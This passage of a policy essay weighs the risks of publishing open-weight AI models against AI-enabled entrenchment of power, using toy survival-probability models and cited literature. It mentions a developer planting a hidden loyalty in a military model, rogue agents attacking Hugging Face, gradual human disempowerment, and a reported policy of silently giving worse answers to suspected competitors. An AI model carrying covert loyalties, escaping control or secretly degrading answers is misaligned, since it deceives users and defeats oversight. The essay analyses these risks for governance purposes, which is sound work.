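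*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, analyses the loss of this safeguard in three scenarios. In the first, a head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems built to obey him personally. In the second, a developer hides a loyalty to himself in a model, which the army then adopts without knowing. In the third, a small group has sole access to AI that is superb at planning, hacking and weapons design. In each case, the plotters need far fewer people to agree with them. The paper is about seizing power, but the same changes would help a ruler keep it, because replacing soldiers with machines also removes people who might have changed sides.

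To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a ruler depends on 20 people, each of whom has an independent 0.5% chance a year of successfully turning against him. His yearly risk is 1 − 0.995^20, or about 9.5%. If AI lets him depend on only two of them, the risk falls to about 1%. But this calculation ignores that the remaining two would know how much he needed them. Whoever can update the models or change their instructions might be in a better position to remove him than any general was. Conflict among insiders could therefore become rarer but no less dangerous.

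Protesters often succeed by persuading the police and army not to shoot, so replacing those forces with automated ones would make protests less likely to succeed. AI could also identify organisers before a crowd gathers. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, employed about 91,000 people and used well over 100,000 informers to watch a population of about 16 million. With AI, a government could read far more messages with far fewer staff.

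Martin Beraja and colleagues found in *AI-tocracy* (2023) that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later protests. But the East German government knew a great deal about its opponents and still fell after it lost Soviet backing and its security forces did not fire on the crowds in Leipzig in 1989. Surveillance can make protests less frequent, but no government has yet used machines to defeat an uprising when its human police stood aside.

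A ruler who replaces people with AI also starts to depend on the AI. Its faults would be harder to contain than those of an army, because thousands of copies of one model share the same weaknesses. A hidden instruction or a successful hack might turn all of them at once, whereas an army seldom changes sides in the same minute. The rogue OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face are a reminder that even a leading developer can lose control of its systems. This makes perfect stability less plausible, but it's a poor source of hope. If the AI stopped obeying the ruler, it might not obey anyone else either, so his fall wouldn't count as a recovery. (People could also lose influence gradually to AI with no ruler involved.)

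### Money and rivals abroad

Economic failure can leave a ruler unable to pay his soldiers and reward his allies, and it can make him unpopular. Nord and Lindberg count economic mismanagement among the errors that have cost would-be dictators their legitimacy. Some earlier researchers had concluded that economic crises don't destabilise dictatorships, but Geddes and colleagues point out that the underlying data recorded only transitions to democracy, so a crisis that replaced one autocrat with another would have been missed.

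If AI and robots did most of the work, a ruler's income would depend less on whether people were willing to work for him. A general strike would do him little harm, and he could pay his remaining supporters even while most of the population was poor. Oil already gives some governments similar independence. AI might also reduce the policy mistakes that cause crises, although a ruler can ignore its advice as easily as he can ignore an economist's.

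Machines need chips, spare parts and electricity, though. The most advanced chips come from a supply chain spread over several countries, so foreign governments could still put pressure on a ruler who no longer depended on his own workers. That pressure would weaken as he stockpiled supplies or took control of the factories.

Foreign armies have ended some of the worst regimes, including Hitler's, which lasted less than thirteen years. Caplan thought free countries also threaten totalitarian states in a quieter way, because a future leader who sees how people live there may lose faith in the system he is supposed to inherit. In his chapter *The totalitarian threat* (2008), he estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand, a figure he repeated on Econlib (2008). He lowered the estimate to 0.1% if the number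 of independent countries didn't fall, and raised it to 25% if only one country remained. He admitted that these numbers involved guesswork, but the gap between them shows how much his worry depended on the absence of rival countries.

Rivals don't guarantee recovery. North Korea's ruling family has been in power since the 1940s, even though South Korea has been a prosperous democracy for the last few decades. Nuclear weapons now help protect the regime from invasion, and Chinese support cushions it from economic pressure. An AI-backed regime might similarly be secure at home but unable to conquer other countries. People elsewhere could then remain free, which would limit the yearly harm L, but h might still be very low for people living under the regime.

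AI could give one state a decisive military lead that lets it remove its rivals. Dario Amodei fears that an authoritarian government could do this. The lead would have to be large enough to overcome other countries' nuclear weapons and AI, and the ruler would have to use it before they caught up. Alternatively, the major powers might agree to share control and protect one another's governments. This could entrench all of their rulers, but each would have to trust the others not to exploit a new advantage.

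### The difference between long and permanent

Closing off some of these exits would make a regime last longer, but would not necessarily make it permanent. If a ruler's yearly risk of removal stays at 10%, he has a fair chance of surviving the first few years, but his chance of staying in power forever is zero.

Now suppose the risk starts at 10% a year and falls smoothly by half every five years as he closes one exit after another. If a risk changes over time, the chance of surviving it is e^(−*T*), where *T* is the yearly rate added up over the whole period. For this ruler, *T* stays finite even if the period is endless:

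*T* = 0.10 × 5 / ln 2 ≈ 0.72.

The ruler's total risk of losing power, over all future time, is therefore the same as his risk over about 7.2 years at the starting rate. His chance of never losing power is e^(−0.72), or about 49%.

| Years from the start | Chance he is still in power, risk constant | Chance he is still in power, risk halving every five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61% | 70% |
| 10 | 37% | 58% |
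| 20 | 14% | 51% |
| 50 | 0.7% | 49% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 49% |

The example is illustrative, and its result depends on the assumed speed of entrenchment. If the risk of losing power took ten years to halve, the chance of permanent rule would be about 24%, and if it took twenty, about 6%. Lowering the risk in yearly steps instead of smoothly changes the example's result from 49% to about 45%.

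At 10 units of harm a year and a discount rate of 0.02, the yearly harm adds up to a discounted total of about 83 units if the risk is constant and about 270 if it falls. Yet the two cases are hard to tell apart in the first five years, when opponents would have the best chance of acting.

A ruler's yearly chance of losing power may fall for a while without reaching zero. If accidents, quarrels among insiders and foreign shocks always kept that chance at 0.1% or more, his regime would certainly end, though it might take a thousand years. Imperfect AI and changing aims could also keep the chance from falling below that level. At a 2% discount rate, this minimum would reduce the yearly part of the loss only from 500 to 476, but it would matter enormously to someone who, like Toby Ord, counts future people equally.

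It is hard to tell from historical records whether rulers entrench themselves in this way. Suppose half of all new regimes face a constant 18% risk of falling each year and the other half a constant 2%. The average risk starts at 10%. After twenty years, nearly all the high-risk regimes have fallen, so the survivors face an average risk of about 2.4%. An observer would see old regimes falling less often than young ones, even though no regime had become more secure and all of them would eventually end.

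The claim that AI could make a regime permanent therefore rests partly on evidence and partly on conjecture. Regimes usually survive their leaders' natural deaths, rulers have fallen because soldiers and officials deserted them, and facial recognition seems to have reduced protests in China. Nobody has shown that AI can replace enough soldiers and officials to make desertion harmless to a ruler, that such systems would keep following the ruler's orders for decades, or that a ruler could keep foreign rivals from catching up. The claim that the remaining risks to the regime would keep shrinking, rather than settle at some low level, is more speculative still. There is no example of AI making a regime permanent, and there couldn't be one yet, because the technology is only a few years old.

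80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* gives some chance that AI, surveillance and autonomous weapons will soon make lasting totalitarian rule feasible, but considers this less likely than some other global catastrophes. That seems reasonable given the evidence, but there is still a serious risk that AI could help a regime last much longer without making it permanent. Historically, the chance of such a regime losing power has been about 5% a year. AI would only have to cut that to 1% to raise the average length of its rule from 20 years to 100.

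## Dating the point of no return: sudden releases and gradual entrenchment

Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. Until then, the company could have tested the model longer or kept it closed, and anyone who objected knew which company to approach. It is usually harder to date when control becomes entrenched, because a ruler can build it through many legal steps, most of them minor.

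In *On Democratic Backsliding*, the political scientist Nancy Bermeo (2016) calls this process "executive aggrandizement" and gives Turkey as an example. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party won the 2002 election, and parliament passed more than 500 laws in his first two years in office. In 2004 a new penal code let prosecutors charge journalists for discussing subjects the authorities considered controversial. In 2010 voters approved constitutional changes that let the president name 14 of the 17 Constitutional Court judges. A 2014 law gave the justice minister more control over the body that oversees judges, and within six months more than 3,000 judges had lost their posts. Elected officials made all these changes, and it's hard to say which, if any, was the point of no return.

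### Reviewing an act and noticing a process

Because a release happens on a particular day, somebody can review it beforehand. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), Tse, Galeev and colleagues at Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI propose a procedure for such a review. A developer would publish a model in the "green zone", where the risk is acceptable even if users strip out its safeguards. It would release a "yellow zone" model in stages or only to vetted users, and suspend the release of a "red zone" model.

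They give Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. Vetted security partners tested it first, more users then got access through Z.ai's service, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Yet the model later built working attacks on six Firefox releases. A review date helps only if the reviewers have a limit and apply it, and Tse and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. Özcan and colleagues add that the decision rests entirely with the developer.

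AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that regulators should permit powerful open models by default, and restrict them only on reasonably confident evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. That rule is sensible for a policy that officials can tighten later, but less so for a single release, because the most convincing evidence may come from what people do with the weights after they are published.

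A gradual process has no obvious moment for review. Suppose the governing party in the earlier example first uses its licensed models to catch tax fraud, then to check benefit claims, then to guard the border and finally to monitor protests. Each use looks like a modest extension of the one before. Someone has to notice the pattern, and enough people have to agree on how far the expansion may go.

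Gradual entrenchment of political power is hard to mobilize against. Bermeo points out that new electoral boundaries or registration rules may seem too obscure to bring people onto the streets, and that a government can dismiss protesting judges and journalists as special interests. The opposition lacks what she calls the "bright spark" that would start a mass movement. In *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, Haggard (2021) uses sixteen cases to argue that small, successive abuses of power divide and disorient a government's opponents.

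### Losing influence before losing control

In *The date of AI Takeover*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argued that people often try to predict the wrong date. He argued that people who want to reduce the risk from AI should care about the day when they can no longer do much about it. That day could come years before any AI is visibly in charge. For example, AI might be earning so much money that no government could slow it down, even though each system was still weak. Or AI-written propaganda might have divided the public so badly that nobody could persuade governments to act.

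Kokotajlo's argument is about AI systems taking power, but it also applies to people who use AI to keep power. Suppose a governing party automates much of the police in 2030, fills the courts with loyal judges in 2032, and refuses to leave office after losing an election in 2035. Most people would date the loss of democracy to 2035, although the last good chance to prevent it may have been in 2031.

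Kokotajlo allowed that influence might fade over several years. In that case, the date of the point of no return depends partly on how it is defined. In the earlier example, a ruler's yearly risk of removal starts at 10% and halves every five years, so he doesn't become irremovable on any particular day. He passes the point of no return after five years if people treat a yearly risk below 5% as too low to rely on, and after about eleven and a half years if they set the limit at 2%.

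*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose influence without anyone planning it. Markets and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does this work more cheaply, a company that keeps its human staff loses business to one that doesn't, and a government that keeps human officials may fall behind its rivals abroad. Each replacement makes sense to whoever decides on it, but together they remove the need to keep people content.

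A remedy in one area can also weaken people's position in another. If workers lose their wages, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would then rely on the state for their living, and the state would no longer need their taxes. Few people would see a reason to object if the economy were growing and public services were improving.

Kulveit and colleagues cite states that live on oil revenue and answer less to their citizens as evidence that a state's dependence on its citizens matters. Norway is a partial counterexample because it remained a democracy after it found oil, although it was already a stable one and still taxes its people heavily. This suggests that good institutions can survive a fall in that dependence if they are built beforehand, but it is little evidence of what would happen if the state hardly needed anyone.

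*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar accounts for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while humans gradually lose influence. If mass unemployment caused riots or a financial crisis, progress might stall and people might get the clear warning that is missing from these accounts.

A crisis could also come too late to help. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a gradual loss of control in which small disruptions wear down a society's resilience until one critical event causes a catastrophe. Anyone who dated the loss of control to that event would overlook the earlier years when people could still have prevented it.

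### When small releases add up

Each release has a date, but releases also form a series, so their risk can build gradually. Developers often judge a new open-weight model by its marginal risk over existing models, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review of the evidence, warned that this practice could produce a "boiling frog" scenario, in which individually acceptable increases in risk add up to a substantial one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) repeats the warning.

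The 2025 edition proposes setting a tolerable level of total risk before measuring what each release adds. In the earlier series of releases, each 5% more dangerous than the last, regulators with a limit of 50% above the starting level would approve eight releases and stop the ninth, which would bring the total to 55% above it.

A fixed limit is hard for one developer to apply alone. If a competitor has already published an equally dangerous model, withholding the ninth release protects hardly anyone, as the marginal test correctly implies. But every developer can make the same argument, so the total rises. The limit therefore has to bind all of them, or at least enough to slow the rise.

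*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the research centre GovAI, considers company policies that allow weaker safeguards when rivals have weakened theirs. It warns that standards could erode slowly, or collapse if one company's defection leads many others to lower their safeguards at the same time.

### Decisions that come before a release

Even for a single model, the decisive step may come before publication. A developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data so the model never learns it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence that this can prevent harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful abilities. Tse and colleagues note that a user can still supply the missing information when running the model. A review just before publication comes too late to add this safeguard,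 unless the developer is willing to train the model again. By then the developer has also paid for the training, which makes it harder to cancel the release.

A thief could also take the decision away from the developer. The 2026 edition found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but warned that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers and that securing hardware supply chains and buildings would probably take years. If a company trains a dangerous model before it can protect the weights, the point of no return may be the day training ends, and outsiders might never learn when a theft took place.

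### When entrenchment is sudden

Rulers can also seize power in a day. On 28 February 1933, the day after a fire in the German parliament building, an emergency decree suspended civil liberties and stayed in force until the Nazi regime fell. In 1992 Peru's elected president, Alberto Fujimori, suspended the constitution. Bermeo counted five such "executive coups" in the 1990s, including Fujimori's, and only one in a democracy from 2000 to 2013, in Niger. Another followed in Tunisia, where the president suspended parliament in July 2021 and then ruled by decree.

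A sudden seizure of power gives opponents a clear warning, which a gradual one does not. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, members of parliament climbed over fences to reach the chamber and voted it down within hours. They succeeded partly because the soldiers sent to stop them were reluctant to use force. If automated forces had carried out the order, the warning would have been just as clear, but parliament might not have had time to act on it.

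Some coups could also begin with a secret step taken on a specific date. A developer who plants a hidden loyalty in a military model makes the crucial decision during training, perhaps years before he uses that loyalty.

Many governments combine gradual and sudden methods to entrench their power. Political Violence at a Glance's *The Anatomy of Backsliding* describes how Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary weakened the courts and the press after 2010, then used the Covid-19 pandemic to extend its emergency powers.

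Slow decline does have the advantage of leaving some institutions working while people respond. Bermeo thought this made it preferable to the coups of the past. Writing at the end of 2015, she gave two hopeful examples. Venezuela's opposition had just won a two-thirds majority in parliament, and Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, had said he would not run again in 2017.

Ecuador recovered some of its lost checks. Correa left office, and in 2018 voters restored the presidential term limits his party had abolished. In Venezuela, the government-controlled Supreme Court annulled the new parliament's laws. At the end of 2015, an observer could easily have thought Venezuela was recovering faster.

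### Estimating the deadline

People who want to stop a gradual process need to know when to start. A simple estimate is

**latest useful start = (threshold − present level) / yearly growth − time needed to notice and act.**

The answer is in years from now, so a negative number means that the deadline has passed.

Suppose a government's AI could do 20% of police and administrative work if the human staff refused to, and that this share grows by 10 percentage points a year. Once the share reaches some threshold, a refusal no longer restrains the government. Suppose also that people need five years to notice the trend, agree on a response and change the law. These numbers are invented, although successful reversals of democratic decline have come, on average, about five years after the decline began.

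If the threshold is 60%, the government reaches it in (60 − 20)/10, or four years. Since the response takes five years, people should have started a year ago. If the threshold is 80%, the government reaches it in six years, and they have a year to spare. Experts who agree on every measurement could therefore still disagree about whether it is already too late, because they disagree about the threshold.

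The estimate also assumes steady growth and a fixed threshold, but growth may speed up. If the share rises by half every year, it still goes from 20% to 30% in the first year, so early measurements can't distinguish this from a steady rise of ten points a year. The threshold may also fall, because a government facing weaker courts and a frightened opposition needs less automation to resist them.

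| Assumption | Threshold now 60% | Threshold now 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Share grows by 10 points a year | 1 year ago | 1 year from now |
| Share grows by half each year | 2.3 years ago | 1.6 years ago |
| Share grows by 10 points a year, threshold falls by 5 | 2.3 years ago | 1 year ago |

Action after a missed deadline may still work, because the threshold may be higher than people fear. Suppose it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 40% and 100%, and the share grows by 10 percentage points a year. If people start today and their response takes effect when the share is 70%, they have an even chance of being in time. That chance falls to one in three if they wait a year and to one in six if they wait two. When nobody knows the threshold, each year of delay lowers the chance of acting in time, even if no particular year is clearly the last.

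Faster detection extends the deadline. If noticing the problem takes two of the five years, and a published survey every six months cuts that to half a year, the deadline for a 60% threshold moves from a year ago to half a year from now.

The same estimate works for open-weight models, where the threshold is the level of ability at which a model becomes dangerous. In the earlier example of a six-month buffer and a defence that takes five years to build, the builders should have started four and a half years before the capability first appeared. The developer of a particular model can cancel its release until the moment of publication, so the deadline for starting a vaccine programme may have passed years before the developer has to decide.

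### What to watch

To track people's gradual loss of influence, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital. They also suggest counting the major corporate decisions AI systems make and tracking the use of AI in courts, lawmaking and security forces. They leave open where the thresholds lie and how to tell whether AI is helping people or displacing their influence.

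These measures were designed for a world in which power passes to AI systems, so they provide little information about which people control the AI. A country with a large AI industry could still have free elections and strong courts. To detect entrenched control, observers would also need to know how many police and military functions could continue without human consent, who can change the instructions of the models involved, and whether the courts and opposition parties have comparable models. They could also check whether the remedies still work, for example by counting how often the government obeys court orders to stop using an AI system.

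For open-weight models, the most useful measure is the result of a worst-case test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that as models get larger, the gap in dangerous abilities widens between a safeguarded model and one with its safeguards removed, so a reassuring result from the safeguarded version becomes less informative. Testers should add up the results across releases and compare the total with a fixed limit.

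Developers already use some early warnings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that in 2025 several companies strengthened their safeguards as a precaution, after announcing that new models had triggered these warnings or that they couldn't rule out that the models had crossed a threshold. But it also found that companies' frameworks typically contain no explicit numerical limits on risk, unlike those in aviation or nuclear power.

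The limit for releases can also change. Tse and colleagues argue that how much capability is safe to publish depends partly on how well a society can withstand misuse. If governments improve DNA screening and hospitals update their software, a model that would have been too dangerous to release one year may be acceptable later. Testers therefore have to measure those defences as regularly as they measure the models, because raising the limit based on promised defences would permit a release before anyone is protected.

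## Arguments over which mistake is worse

Even a government that accurately measured its models, its defences and its own growing powers might not know which mistake is worse. Some writers think a careless release is worse, because it could kill so many people that little would be left to repair. Others think entrenched control is worse, because it removes the people and institutions that repair mistakes, including mistakes about AI. Still others doubt that either mistake has to be permanent.

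### The case that release is worse

The best-known form of this argument concerns dangerous inventions in general. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares technological progress to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

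The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. That is, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes in secret, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate. People's motives also vary so widely that a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

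Nick Bostrom's main example in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" is an alternative history in which anyone could have built an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. The physicists who discovered the easier method could not have kept it secret for long, since others would have rediscovered it, and hundreds of people acting independently might each have destroyed a city.

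A weapon could threaten civilisation even if it takes some skill and time to make. Bostrom imagines that five semi-skilled people need a year to build one device. If it is a small nuclear bomb, most cities probably survive. If it is a pathogen that can kill billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because only one group has to succeed. A published model would matter most if it let such a team do what only rare experts could do before. Nobody has shown that a current model does this.

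The argument depends heavily on how many groups could try. If *n* groups each have an independent chance *p* of succeeding in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in 10,000, the yearly risk is 0.1% with ten groups and 63% with 10,000 groups.

Bostrom also explains why modestly reducing the number of willing attackers would achieve little. Nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. Suppose a million people are willing, and the number needed could be anything from one to a million, with each power of ten equally likely. Halving the number of willing people helps only if the number needed is between 500,000 and a million. That range covers 0.3 of the six powers of ten, so the risk falls by about 5%. Cutting the number of willing people a thousandfold would halve the risk.

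In 2023 Elizabeth Seger and colleagues applied similar concerns to AI in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They accepted that openness had been good for most software and AI. But they expected the risks of publishing some models in the near future to outweigh the benefits, and thought developers should not publish those models, at least initially. Developers could pursue some of the same benefits in other ways, such as giving selected researchers access. Selective access works better for research than for dispersing power, since whoever grants it can usually withdraw it.

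### The case that entrenchment is worse

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, responds to a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models and possibly licences to develop them. Howard starts from the premise that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless, just as nobody can build a computer that cannot send a blackmail threat. He argues that a regulator that insists on a guarantee will therefore confine the public to a narrow service, while people inside a few companies use the full model. The insiders can use it to build the next model faster, so their advantage grows. Everyone else who wants power will try to join them or steal the weights.

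Howard argues that if AI stops improving before it becomes extremely powerful, licensing is unnecessary but the damage is tolerable. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, licensing gives it to a small group that others may never be able to dislodge. Licensing is therefore most dangerous in the very case its supporters use to justify it. This is a strong reply to anyone who treats licensing as a precaution with little downside. It does not show that release is safer, because publishing the weights would also be most dangerous in that case.

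Two of Howard's claims are also hard to reconcile. He thinks trying to stop weights from spreading is pointless because they are so easy to copy, yet he fears that restriction will entrench an elite. If weights leak that easily, the elite won't keep its monopoly for long. Restriction could still give criminals and governments a head start over people who obey the law, which would be harmful but not necessarily permanent.

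In July 2023, he also thought society had time to learn before regulating, and cited a forecast that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1%. An open-weight model has since built working attacks on Firefox, so waiting now looks riskier, whether or not the forecast is right.

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), Databricks co-founder Andy Konwinski argues more directly that concentrated control prevents people from correcting mistakes. He writes that medicine, aviation and engineering progressed because talented people could openly challenge assumptions and find errors. If AI could endanger humanity, he wants more of the best researchers working on the problem, not only those employed by a few secretive companies.

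Konwinski's example is an Anthropic policy from mid-2026 that allowed the company's systems to silently give worse answers to users who appeared to be training a competing model. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected, but Konwinski complains that the company assumed the decision was its own to make. Outsiders could still get the policy corrected because they found out about it, could criticise it freely and had other suppliers. The same complaint might achieve nothing if a single developer controlled the only capable models and had the government's protection.

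Konwinski takes the danger of misuse seriously and rejects "openness at all costs". He wants a research commons, paid for partly by governments and philanthropists, with enough computing power to work near the frontier. So someone can oppose concentrated control without wanting every model released.

Another argument is that the people in charge may cause the catastrophe themselves. To stop anyone from using a technology that could destroy civilisation, Bostrom imagined everybody wearing a "freedom tag", a device around the neck with cameras and microphones whose recordings AI would check in real time. Vitalik Buterin (2025), who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain network, replies in *d/acc* that central authorities are often the source of the risk. He notes that research funded by several governments may have started the Covid-19 pandemic, though its origin is still disputed. He thinks armed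 forces are the most likely source of an AI disaster, and expects governments to exempt them from safety rules. If he is right, keeping models from the public would not remove the greatest danger.

Buterin does not think spreading power is enough. Where attack is easier than defence, he expects a constant risk of catastrophe, or of somebody posing as a protector and holding power permanently. He therefore wants to speed up technologies that help defenders without strengthening a central authority, such as air filters, secure software and vaccines that ordinary medical facilities could make.

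If that takes too long, Buterin would hold developers, users and even the owners of hacked equipment liable for damage. As a last resort, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop unless three international bodies signed a permission every week. Each permission would cover every chip, so the signatories couldn't exempt any army or company, although they could still threaten to stop everyone. Buterin regards both measures as temporary, because he expects laptops to do within five years what only a supercomputer can do today.

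Bostrom had already conceded much of this. He warned that if a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress". He also accepted that a surveillance system built for emergencies might make oppression more likely. But he thought such a system would take many years to build, whereas a dangerous discovery might give only hours or days of warning. He and Buterin therefore disagree mainly about whether decentralised defences could be ready in time.

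### The case that neither has to be final

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people can limit the harm from misuse without giving governments exceptional powers. Their 2025 paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, should be the main approach to catastrophic risks. Their 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, also published by the institute, applies this argument to proposals for keeping powerful models from spreading.

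They call a government measure extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons took treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and it worked partly because enriched uranium is scarce. AI has no comparable bottleneck, so they think restrictions would delay its spread by a few months at most. For a longer delay, a government would have to control open-weight models, then paid access to closed ones, and perhaps what researchers may publish. Since other powerful technologies will follow AI, the government could end up keeping these powers permanently.

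The precedents they give support both sides. The American government once restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some, but court rulings and executive decisions eventually removed the restrictions. After terrorists began using dynamite, however, the government expanded its surveillance and the public accepted it. The encryption case is encouraging because a restriction introduced for security didn't last. But it ended in a country with independent courts, companies that wanted strong encryption, and programmers who could protest without much fear. A government with entrenched control over AI might already have removed all of these.

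Their best evidence for resilience comes from computer security. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and teenagers brought down major websites. Companies responded with better patching, automated testing and rewards for people who reported flaws. Tools that find flaws on a scale no human could match have been freely available for years, and defenders have used them effectively.

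The argument is weaker for biology, where some defences take years to build. Kapoor and Narayanan note that governments can make materials and equipment harder for attackers to get, but admit that the American government is bad at the patient, coordinated work that resilience requires. They accept that restricting access might help in the short run, which is compatible with temporarily delaying release while speeding up work on defences.

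Bostrom recommends similar measures as partial protection, such as tracking materials and monitoring disease outbreaks. The main disagreement is about what to do if those measures are not enough.

### Four points of comparison

The strength of these arguments depends on how capable the model is and how concentrated the control would be. In the table below, the first two rows describe releases and the last two describe concentrated control. The entries are judgements about typical examples.

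| Case | Immediate loss | Routes to recovery | Visible in time | Small failures first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published model that is good at hacking | Moderate | Many | Usually | Yes |
| Published model that can guide a pandemic attack | Possibly billions of deaths | Several, but slow | Perhaps not | Perhaps not |
| One dominant AI company, with independent courts | Small | Many | Usually | Yes |
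| A ruler with automated police and no equal abroad | Small to very large | Few or none | Often only in part | Yes, while people can still act on them |

Release looks worst when the comparison is about immediate loss. But "nothing left to correct" describes only losses near extinction, where recovery is also ruled out. Bostrom's threshold of 15% of the world's population would mean over a billion deaths, but about seven billion people would survive, and many of their institutions probably would too.

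Entrenchment looks worst when judged by the ways of recovering from it, mainly because someone is trying to block them. After a release, vaccine makers, software companies and DNA suppliers can work separately, and a failure by one needn't stop the others. If five independent routes each had a 4% chance of succeeding in a given year, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 18%. Under an autocrat, most of the seemingly separate routes, such as elections, court rulings and protests, could fail together if machines replaced the police and soldiers who might refuse orders.

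Being able to see a mistake offers limited protection. A release is easier to notice than gradual entrenchment, but the released model's worst use may stay undiscovered until someone carries it out. Even a recognised mistake can persist if it is profitable. Howard cites leaded petrol, whose inventor knew about lead poisoning because he had suffered from it. The fuel was so profitable that companies developed less harmful alternatives only after legislators changed their incentives.

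Small failures are most useful when they resemble the large failure people want to prevent. Computer attacks come in every size, so a hospital can learn from a minor one to patch its systems before a worse one arrives. Bostrom's cheap nuclear bomb would also give some warning, because people would see a few cities destroyed before civilisation collapsed. A pathogen that kills billions after one release might give no warning. Concentrated control usually produces small failures, such as an unfair contract or a disobeyed court order, but these help only if the people who learn from them can still change the rules.

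### Comparing the same kind of case

Many people who argue that one mistake is worse compare its extreme form with the ordinary form of the other. AI Frontiers warned in August 2025 that precaution could lead to "digital feudalism", in which everyone rents essential AI from a few companies, and judged that the best models at the time gave bad actors only "negligible" advantages. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, similarly writes that the greater risk "right now" is the effect of government restrictions on innovation and liberty. These claims may be reasonable for the models of the day, but we can't use them to decide whether to publish a much more dangerous one.

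The opposite error is to compare a pandemic with the inconvenience of applying for a licence. Bostrom's paper doesn't support that comparison, because he says little about the drawbacks of surveillance and world government and declines to judge whether they would be desirable overall. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an EA Forum post, complains that critics often misread him on this. Bostrom thinks the case for these powers is only as strong as the probability that his hypothesis is true.

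The choice of cases to compare can change which mistake looks worse. Suppose, in an invented example, that an ordinary release causes 25 units of harm and a catastrophic one causes 1,000, counting immediate and later harm together. An ordinary restriction causes 40 units, and permanent entrenchment causes 500. Comparing the catastrophic release with the ordinary restriction makes release look 25 times worse, while comparing permanent entrenchment with the ordinary release makes restriction look 20 times worse.

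A fair comparison must account for the probability of each outcome. If release and restriction each have a 5% chance of leading to their extreme outcome, the expected harm is about 74 units for release and 63 for restriction. If a less capable model lowers the chance of a catastrophic release to 1%, while weak courts raise the chance of permanent entrenchment to 10%, the expected harm is about 35 units for release and 86 for restriction. The preferred choice changes from restriction to release, even though the four possible outcomes are as bad as before.

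A developer can often judge which mistake is worse for a particular model and a particular restriction. If the model's main danger is hacking and the alternative to publishing it is an open-ended government monopoly, publishing is probably the smaller mistake. If the model could guide a pandemic attack and the alternative is a six-month delay that courts can review, withholding it is clearly better. The choice is difficult when a model could guide a pandemic attack and only a government with few remaining checks on its power can withhold it.

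## Choosing when both errors may be permanent: option value on two sides

A developer that keeps a model closed today can still publish it next year, but can never take it back once it is published. People who want to withhold a capable model often rely on this asymmetry. If nobody yet knows whether publication is safe, keeping the weights private seems to leave both choices open. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues advise against publishing some models, at least initially, which fits this reasoning. Winter and Bullock apply a similar idea to governments in *Radical Optionality*, arguing that anyone who believes transformative AI is possible should support radical efforts to keep society's options open.

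The asymmetry certainly holds for the model file, but it may not hold for the decision to release it, because a government or company with exclusive use of the model may later be able to refuse, even if everyone else wants it released.

### Why waiting can be worth more than acting

The theory behind the open-later argument comes from environmental economics. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in *Investment Decisions under Uncertainty* (1974), studied irreversible decisions whose consequences become clearer with time. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, illustrates their idea with a forest that a planner could clear for farming. Clearing it later is worth 140. Keeping it is worth 320 if it turns out to contain valuable genetic information and 60 if it turns out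 to be ordinary. A planner who commits today must make the same choice for both cases, while one who waits can keep the valuable forest and clear the ordinary one.

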